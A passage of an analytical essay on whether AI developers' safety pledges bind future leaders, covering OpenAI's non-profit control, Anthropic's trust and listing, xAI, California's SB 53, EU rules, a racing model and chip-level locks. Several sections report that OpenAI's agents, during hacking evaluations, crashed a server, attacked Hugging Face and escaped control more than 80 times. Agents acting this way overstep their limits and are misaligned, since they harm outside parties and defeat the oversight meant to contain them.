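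The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, objected. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who for OpenAI are all of humanity. After they intervened, OpenAI proposed a public benefit corporation controlled by the non-profit. In October 2025 both offices agreed not to oppose the new plan, on conditions set out in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and in a memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025).

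The non-profit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. The company needs its written approval to change the mission, sell the business or create new shares that vote on directors. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The non-profit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but may not be one of its directors.

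The conditions do less to restrict who can rewrite the arrangement. The non-profit holds its powers through a special class of shares, and the California memorandum lets the non-profit's board decide whether to give those shares up. The board must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change of mission or the loss of its right to appoint directors. This gives the attorney general time to go to court, though not a veto, and the non-profit has to pay for any experts he hires to examine the plan.

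The memorandum ends only if both parties consent in writing, so OpenAI cannot end it alone, but the parties could still renegotiate it. A later state attorney general may have other priorities, or may want OpenAI to keep its jobs in California, which the memorandum mentions several times.

As part of the bargain, OpenAI abolished the cap on investors' returns, and the non-profit received an ordinary stake in the company. Suppose, to simplify both figures, that investors could have taken the first $1 trillion of the company's value under the cap, and that the non-profit now owns a quarter of the shares. If the company is worth $800 billion, the non-profit has $200 billion, where the cap would have left it with nothing. If the company is worth $4 trillion, the non-profit has $1 trillion, where the cap would have given it $3 trillion. The non-profit does better under the new terms if the company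 is worth less than about $1.33 trillion, and worse if it is worth more. The public therefore lost by the exchange if AI makes OpenAI extraordinarily rich, which is when the cap would have mattered most.

The stake also gives the non-profit a reason to be lenient with the company. By September 2026 the stake was worth close to $200 billion, so a delay that lowered OpenAI's value by 5 per cent would cost the non-profit about $10 billion on paper. The company's directors are not allowed to weigh shareholders' profits against safety. But a director could sincerely believe that $10 billion for medical research, which the non-profit funds, would serve the mission better than a delay.

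### Has the non-profit used its power?

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the non-profit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter provided some such evidence in May 2026, when he testified that his committee had formally requested delays to models twice, had caused other delays by asking for more information, and had met no pushback.

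His testimony appears in Not For Private Gain's (2026) review of OpenAI's compliance. The campaign, run by critics of the restructuring, found the testimony encouraging but pointed out that nobody outside the company knows which models the committee delayed, for how long, or why. A company that intended to wait anyway has no reason to resist a delay. A delay that the chief executive opposed would be more informative, but there is no public record of one.

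The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a harder test. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity by its agents to one of its evaluations, but advised that there was no need to stop it. After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company fixed the fault and resumed its hacking evaluations three days later. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone told the safety committee about these warnings. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation that followed.

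The committee consists of part-time directors, and the critics found no sign that the non-profit employs anybody to help supervise the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and described the non-profit as a grant-making organisation. A committee that relies on the company to report problems can halt a release, but it will have trouble recognising when it should. The power to halt releases is also less useful when the danger comes from a model still in training, as it did in July.

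The two boards also have nearly the same members. In September 2026 Kolter was the only non-profit director who did not also sit on the company's board, so if the company's directors made a bad decision, almost the same people would have to overrule it. OpenAI had promised to have a second such director by late October. The two directors it added in July joined both boards, and each runs a company that is a significant customer of OpenAI.

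The critics are advocates who opposed OpenAI's restructuring, and they concede that much of the relevant information is private. On several points they conclude only that OpenAI is presumably complying. Not For Private Gain did confirm one central promise, finding that the company's charter contains the duty to consider only the mission on safety and security. OpenAI is reportedly planning a stock market listing for 2027 or sooner. The listing will show whether the non-profit keeps its right to appoint directors when new investors would prefer to have that right themselves.

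### Musk's attempt to enforce the founding promise

Elon Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years. In February 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. He later dropped that suit and filed a new one in federal court in August. He claimed that they had breached a charitable trust by turning a non-profit into a business and had unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped them. He wanted the court to return more than $130 billion to the non-profit, remove Altman and Brockman, and undo the restructuring, according to *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026).

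OpenAI answered that Musk's donations had come with no condition that it remain a non-profit, and that he had pressed for a for-profit arm and tried to control it. Two law professors testified that they saw nothing wrong with the for-profit arm. According to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, one argument in its favour was that it had generated about $200 billion in value for the non-profit.

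On 18 May 2026, after about 90 minutes of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it never reached these arguments. According to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*, he had three years to bring the charitable trust claim and two to bring the unjust enrichment claim. The jury found that he had known about the conduct in question as early as 2021. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day and dismissed his claims. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit.

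The pension fund that challenged Ken Moelis's contract also lost because it sued too late. Time limits are a particular problem when a company abandons a promise gradually. OpenAI created its subsidiary in 2019, took Microsoft's money in stages and restructured in 2025. A donor who sues at the first step may have too little to complain about, but by the time the change is unmistakable, it may be too late to challenge the steps that mattered most.

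Musk was also a competitor, having started xAI in 2023, and OpenAI's lawyers told the jury that he was trying to sabotage a rival. A competitor has the money and motive to sue that most donors lack, but it has the same motive when no one has broken a promise. The verdict was based on Musk's delay in suing and did not decide whether OpenAI had kept to its charitable purpose. The case did force OpenAI's directors to testify, and without it the public would not know about the safety committee's two delays.

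### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's founders, who left OpenAI in 2020, made their company a public benefit corporation but thought this was not enough. Anthropic explains that this legal form lets directors weigh the public interest but makes them accountable only to shareholders. In 2023 the company therefore announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has places for five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors.

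The trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove directors, at first one and eventually a majority. That majority could then dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, but the trust cannot dismiss him or give him orders itself. If the trustees disagreed with him, they would have to persuade the directors they had already chosen or replace them with others who would act. Meanwhile, employees and investors would have time to organise, as they did at OpenAI.

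Anthropic also included what it called "failsafe" provisions, which let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would grow as the trust gained seats. The company presented the trust as an experiment and wanted to be able to correct mistakes, but stockholders could equally use the provisions to overrule trustees who refused to give way to them. Anthropic did not say in the announcement how large the majority had to be, so outsiders could not work out whether a few big investors and the founders would be enough.

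The trust chose its first director, Jay Kreps of the software company Confluent, in 2024, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. By late 2026 the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The original five trustees included the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who left in 2024. Later appointees include Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whose background in law and international affairs Anthropic emphasised, and Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve.

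Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, says in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the trust looks like a body for good governance and not for AI safety. Christiano's departure and the appointment of a lawyer and an economist fit that description, although backgrounds are weak evidence of how people would vote. The head of a drug company has at least some practice holding back products that fail safety tests. But trustees who choose their own successors can drift far from the founders' concerns without anyone breaking a rule. The trust also did not publicly object in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause.

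### What the stock market listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with regulators in October, describes how votes are divided. The trust holds a share that carries no right to profits but elects a majority of the board, which is four of seven directors according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

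A hostile bidder could therefore buy every share on the market and still lose every vote. Each founder has one vote on how to use the joint share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so any four of them can outvote all the public shareholders, but Amodei can't do it alone. This strongly protects against a hostile bidder, the kind of successor who is hardest to bind, but much less against the founders themselves.

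Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Anthropic is giving employees a class of shares with votes on only a limited set of matters. If he is right, Anthropic's rules allow something close to what happened at OpenAI in 2023, when staff and a popular chief executive defeated the board that was supposed to supervise them, except that Anthropic's employees would not have to threaten to resign.

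This power weakens as the founders leave. On Mowshowitz's reading, the trust will run Anthropic once enough of them have gone. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, adds that when the founders' share disappears, the board will split into three groups of directors serving three-year terms, so that nobody can replace them all at one election. The founders have therefore restrained their successors more tightly than themselves, much as Elster came to expect of constitution-makers. The founders themselves judged that they would be safer in charge than strangers, though they may be right.

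Anthropic has also prepared for the possibility that the trust disappears. If the trust's special share passed to someone not committed to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions, but these are much easier to satisfy than determined trustees would be.

Each founder also holds more than 240 million ordinary shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83. A safety decision that lowered the share price by 10 per cent would cost each of them about $2 billion on paper. They have pledged to give 80 per cent of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, so each would lose about $400 million on the shares they plan to keep. The trustees would lose nothing, which is the best argument for giving them the final say.

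Anthropic's spending commitments may restrict its future leaders more than its voting rules do. In its original safety policy, the company promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause. By the autumn of 2026, it had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with almost $70 billion due within a year. Before the share sale, it had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. That would cover the first year's bills during a pause, but the total commitments were nearly seven times that amount, and Anthropic can meet them only if its revenue keeps growing. Whoever leads the company in 2030 will inherit these contracts as well as the trust, and suppliers will be much quicker to sue than the trustees.

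### DeepMind and xAI

DeepMind's founders sought independence after selling their company. Google bought the London AI laboratory in 2014 for a reported £400 million and agreed to set up an ethics board, but never named its members. In 2019 the magazine *1843* reported that a contract signed at the time of the sale would give an ethics board control of any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind built. If there was such a contract, outsiders could not tell who was entitled to enforce it or whether anyone had.

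DeepMind's founders negotiated with Google for several years for a separate legal status, and one idea was a structure like those non-profits use. They argued that no single company should control such powerful technology. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks. Google owned DeepMind outright and had covered losses of hundreds of millions of pounds a year, so it had little reason to give up control. The founders could threaten to resign, but they could not take the laboratory's computers or research with them. They had far more bargaining power before the sale, when they could still refuse to sell. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, led by Demis Hassabis, one of the founders who had wanted independence.

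xAI started out with a formal public purpose and gave it up. Musk set up the company in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of the form that Anthropic and OpenAI use. CNBC found from state records in 2025 that xAI had ended this status by 9 May 2024. The company made no announcement. Musk controlled it, no trust or non-profit had a veto, and the public whose interests the directors were supposed to consider had no right to object. xAI has since become part of SpaceX, which Musk also runs.

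The change had almost no consequences for xAI, since hardly anyone noticed it for more than a year. At the time, Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its promise to work for the public.

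## Laws and outside evaluators that raise the cost of breaking a pledge

xAI gave up its public purpose without announcing the change, and nobody outside the company had the power to stop it. California has made it harder for large frontier developers to abandon their safety frameworks so quietly. SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires them to follow the frameworks they publish and lets the state's attorney general sue them if they don't.

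### From a pledge to a legal duty

The law's main duties fall on companies that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, according to the law's text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

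The framework must explain how the company decides that a model is dangerous, which safeguards it will then apply, and how it reviews those safeguards before releasing the model or using it extensively in-house. It must also cover outside assessments, the security of model weights and the response to serious incidents. But the company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, so it can comply with the law even if it promises very little, as long as it does what it promised.

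Suppose a company's framework promises that it will test every new model for its ability to help someone make biological weapons. Before SB 53, a new chief executive who skipped the test would have broken a pledge. Now she would also break the law. She has to publish a summary of the company's risk assessments with each new model, and she may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether the company follows its framework. (The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.)

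SB 53 also makes a breach more likely to be discovered. Employees responsible for managing serious safety risks may report violations to the attorney general, and the company may not retaliate against them or use a contract to silence them. The company must also give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally, and must share those concerns with its directors every quarter.

### The fine and the temptation

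The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Reuters reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, which is about $1 million every eight minutes.

Suppose a developer could earn an extra $300 million (*T*) by skipping a promised test and releasing a model a month early. A single $1 million fine would not satisfy *R* ≥ *T*, even if the company were certain to pay it. The attorney general would need to prove 300 violations, or 600 if the company thought it had an even chance of escaping punishment. The law doesn't explain how to count violations, so he could argue that each misleading statement is a separate violation.

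Legislators lowered the bill's maximum penalty, which was $10 million in an earlier version, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. To address opponents' concerns, they also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to a separate analysis for a California State Assembly committee. Dropping the audits made it less likely that anyone would discover a breach.

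An organisation that breaks the law risks more than a fine. A lawsuit can expose internal documents, and some customers will not want a supplier that has broken a safety law. Staff may find it easier to refuse an illegal instruction than an unwise one. These consequences could change the decision of a leader who was already hesitating, but probably not that of a hostile replacement who expects to make hundreds of millions of dollars.

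### Changing the framework first

A chief executive can avoid even the fine by changing the framework before she acts. Suppose the framework requires a safeguard that will take six months to build, and she wants to release the model now. She would break the law by releasing it under the existing framework, but if she first deletes the requirement, she only has to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. No regulator has to approve her reasons. She could release the model before she publishes the change, although the report that accompanies the model must not be misleading.

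SB 53 therefore does much more to deter a company from breaking a promise secretly than from abandoning it openly. The law allows changes like Anthropic's rewriting of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company announced and explained at length. A company could also put its most demanding promises in a separate document and argue that only a weaker document is its legal framework.

Having to explain a change still has some effect. Anthropic's employees cited this obligation when colleagues proposed weakening a safeguard, even though only the company's own policy required an explanation. A waiting period would restrain a successor more. If a weaker framework took effect only six months after publication, the chief executive in the example would gain nothing by deleting the requirement, because the safeguard would be ready by then.

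### Complaints and lawsuits

In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards against models that deceive people or sabotage safety research if they also pose a high cybersecurity risk. The group said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, which had reached that risk level, without those safeguards. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". A company that writes its own legal duties can benefit from vague wording, because the attorney general must establish what it promised before he can prove a violation.

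SB 53's rules on disclosure and enforcement also didn't cover the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's computers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which cites *Politico*. The law makes companies report some cases in which a model deceives its developer. But they must report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and the break-in didn't physically hurt anyone.

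California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November 2026. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but failed to follow its own internal policies. He also says the company admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

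Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. Unlike SB 53's fine, this penalty grows with those profits. But losing the profits isn't enough to deter a company that might win in court. If its chance of winning were 50%, the penalty would have to be at least twice the profits to remove the incentive for risky practices.

A court order could restrain OpenAI's future leaders more than a fine would. It would apply to the company whoever ran it, and a new chief executive couldn't rewrite it the way she could rewrite a framework. She would have to persuade a judge to change it or the attorney general to support her. Florida's attorney general has also sued OpenAI and asked for a temporary injunction to stop it from working on frontier models without outside oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue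 AI agents conducting hacking attacks*.

Laws against deception don't require a company to keep every promise, though. "We monitor our agents constantly" is false when the company says it if nobody is watching them. "We will pause if our models become dangerous" is harder to challenge as deceptive, because the leaders may have meant it and later changed their minds. A successor can usually drop a safety practice lawfully if she also stops advertising it. The threat of a lawsuit may encourage her to promise less, although SB 53 limits this by requiring the company to publish something.

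### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar to SB 53 but has a higher maximum fine of $3 million for repeated violations. It also gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, where California usually gives them 15 days. The shorter deadline may help outsiders learn of a problem sooner, but the maximum fine is still far smaller than a $300 million gain from breaking a pledge.

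The European Union's AI Act could make a much larger difference. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $65 billion could owe nearly $2 billion, so it would have reason to give up the $300 million if it thought its chance of paying the maximum was more than about 15 per cent.

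The European law also requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, whatever their own frameworks promise, so a new chief executive can't remove the duty by rewriting the company's framework. The Commission can test a model itself and order the company to restrict or withdraw it. But the Commission has to be willing to use these powers against some of the world's richest companies, and it may be unlikely to impose the maximum fine for a first offence.

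A law that covers every competitor can also reduce the temptation to break a promise. A company that delays a model loses fewer customers if its rivals have to delay theirs too. This may be one reason OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, said in August 2026 that the law should go further. An expert cited in Fortune (2026) suggested another possible motive, that tougher rules could protect OpenAI's lead by hindering its competitors.

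### Evaluators inside the company

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access much like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Such evaluators could see a problem while a model is still in training, whereas reports published at release come too late for that. OpenAI's staff had noticed suspicious activity before the attack on Hugging Face but carried on with their tests. An outsider with the same information and no stake in the schedule might have objected. Evaluators raise *p*, the chance that somebody notices a breach. They raise the penalty for a breach only if they can tell people who will punish the company.

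Outside evaluators' right to speak is as important as their access. SB 53 protects employees who report dangers, but legislators removed contractors from that protection, so evaluators might have the same access as employees without the same legal safeguards. Their contracts could give them the right to publish their concerns, or at least to tell a regulator.

The pledges are voluntary, so a later chief executive could end outside evaluators' access or replace a critical evaluator with a friendlier one. She would face questions about the decision, but she might prefer them to a damaging report. An evaluator would be harder to remove if the company had to give six months' notice and let the evaluator publish a final statement.

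California's investigation of OpenAI shows that a company more readily welcomes outsiders it has chosen than those it hasn't. In his complaint, Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. It has also published independent reports on the Hugging Face attack, but investigating a past attack is different from monitoring work that might lead to another.

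### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Amodei, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman of OpenAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. According to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, the accord is a self-described "statement of principles" that commits the companies to "robust internal controls". It also provides for an external auditor and a board committee at each company.

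Trump said he would appoint somebody to oversee the accord, and on 4 October he named Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". But no court can enforce the accord, and any company can withdraw. The main deterrent is probably the risk of angering the president, who can influence government contracts and regulation. He opposes slowing AI development, so he might not object if a company withdrew to move faster. His term ends in January 2029, and his successor may care about the accord even less.

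An auditor could still make the accord more useful than its legal status suggests by publishing the findings. If the auditor reports only to the company's board, a new chief executive with the board's support has little to fear.

### A race with optional commitments

Voluntary commitments can work better when a competitor or an institution punishes companies that break them. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies this with a model of two teams racing to build a valuable technology. Each team takes safety precautions either at every step or never. Precautions cost a little and slow the team down. The first team to finish wins a large prize, which the teams share if they tie, but a team that skipped precautions may suffer a disaster and lose everything.

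In the main example, an unsafe team works 1.5 times as fast as a safe one. The prize is worth 100 for each step a safe team needs to reach it. The table shows roughly what a team earns per step, leaving out the small cost of precautions and the small profits teams make along the way.

| Chance of disaster | Each of two safe teams | Each of two unsafe teams | An unsafe team against a safe one |
|---|---|---|---|
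| 20% | 50 | 60 | 120 |
| 50% | 50 | 37.5 | 75 |
| 90% | 50 | 7.5 | 15 |

In the model, a safe team that races an unsafe one earns almost nothing. When the chance of disaster is 50 per cent, each team therefore does better by skipping precautions whatever the other does, although both would earn more if both took them. This conflict arises when the chance of disaster is between about 33 and 78 per cent. Below that range, the teams earn more in total by taking the risk. Above it, safe teams have the advantage without intervention.

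Han and colleagues then let the teams promise each other, before the race starts, that they will act safely. The promise takes effect only if both agree, and a team that refuses may take risks without being punished. A team that promises and then cheats can be slowed down as punishment. In one version, its competitor imposes the punishment and also loses some speed. In the other, an outside institution imposes it.

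The simulation had 100 teams, which tended to copy whichever strategies earned more and occasionally tried something new. When the risk was in the lower part of the middle range, the most successful teams promised to be safe, kept their promise if the other team also promised, and punished teams that broke theirs. If the other team refused to promise, they took risks too. At a 50 per cent risk, a team that refuses to promise therefore earns 37.5 against them, but would earn 50 if it promised and kept its word. When the risk was higher, teams that were safe without promising did best.

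The punishment has to hurt the cheat more than the honest team that imposes it. Suppose it cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5. If it cuts the honest team's speed only from 1 to 0.7, the honest team can still win. If it stops the honest team, the cheat wins even at 0.5. In the simulations, cheating sometimes survived when punishing slowed the honest team this much.

Punishing every unsafe team, including those that had promised nothing, also discouraged risk-taking when the risk was low and the teams would have gained from it. Voluntary commitments avoided this because teams could openly refuse them. SB 53 similarly penalises a company that breaks its framework but not one that promised little. However, it gives competitors no way to respond to a company with a weak framework, whereas in the model refusing a commitment is unattractive because competitors respond to it.

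This benefit depends on the model's assumption that a disaster harms only the team that took the risk. At a 20 per cent risk, two unsafe teams together earn 20 more per step than two safe ones. If there were also a 20 per cent chance of a disaster in which the public lost more than 100 per step, society would be better off if both teams were safe. Punishing all unsafe teams would then be the right policy, and the freedom to refuse would be a weakness.

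The model also leaves out most of what makes a promise hard to enforce on a successor. In the model, teams always recognise cheating, and a cheat can't pay its competitor to overlook it. Each team follows one strategy for the whole race, so a leader can't promise safety in good faith and then hand over to somebody who wants to take risks. Han and colleagues' results come from calculation and simulation, not from observing companies. The results support agreements with reliable punishment, which the White House accord lacks.

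### Chips that their owner can't unlock

A company's pledge would not have to depend on anyone's willingness to punish violations if its computer chips could prevent them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that checks what the chip is doing. If someone tried to open the case, the device would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip.

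The owner could use the second processor to make what Petrie and colleagues call a binding commitment. She would set a rule, such as a limit on the computation used to train any one model, that she couldn't remove for a fixed period. The processors would keep a running count for each model and block any step that would exceed the limit. Competitors could verify that she had set the rule.

Suppose a company locks its chips for three years and gets a new chief executive after one. She can't override the lock, and there is no charity or trustee for her to persuade, but she can still buy or rent unrestricted chips. If replacements would cost $5 billion and the delay another $3 billion, breaking the commitment would cost $8 billion, and the lock will restrain her only if she would gain less than that.

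Two competitors could also use such locks to restrain each other without either having to trust the other first. They could take turns locking a tenth of their chips at a time, so that neither would have locked a much larger share than the other. If they agreed to renew each lock six months before it expired, a company that failed to renew would give its competitor six months' warning.

Nobody has yet built a system that could do all this securely. The cases would have to withstand attacks by governments, and competitors would need to trust the factories that made the cases. Petrie and colleagues think some version is feasible but could take several years to develop, and that early versions may have to compromise on security.

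Software updates are another difficulty. The processors need them to fix security flaws, but whoever can approve an update may be able to remove the rule, and the company could try to persuade that person to do so. To prevent this, the designers would have to include a permanent layer of software that rejected any update weakening the commitment. Petrie and colleagues think this is probably not feasible in early versions, partly because nobody could later correct a mistake in that layer.

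The processors also can't check every promise a company might want to make. They can count computing operations, but they can't detect whether someone is searching for a software flaw to repair it or to exploit it. A promise not to train an unsafe model is too vague for a chip to enforce. A company could evade even a limit on computing power by training several smaller models separately and combining them into one system.

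A lock that worked perfectly would recreate the problem of an unbreakable promise. If the company found after a year that its limit was preventing an important safety experiment, it would have to wait two more years or find other chips. A shorter lock would reduce that danger, but a successor who wanted to break the promise would also have a shorter wait.
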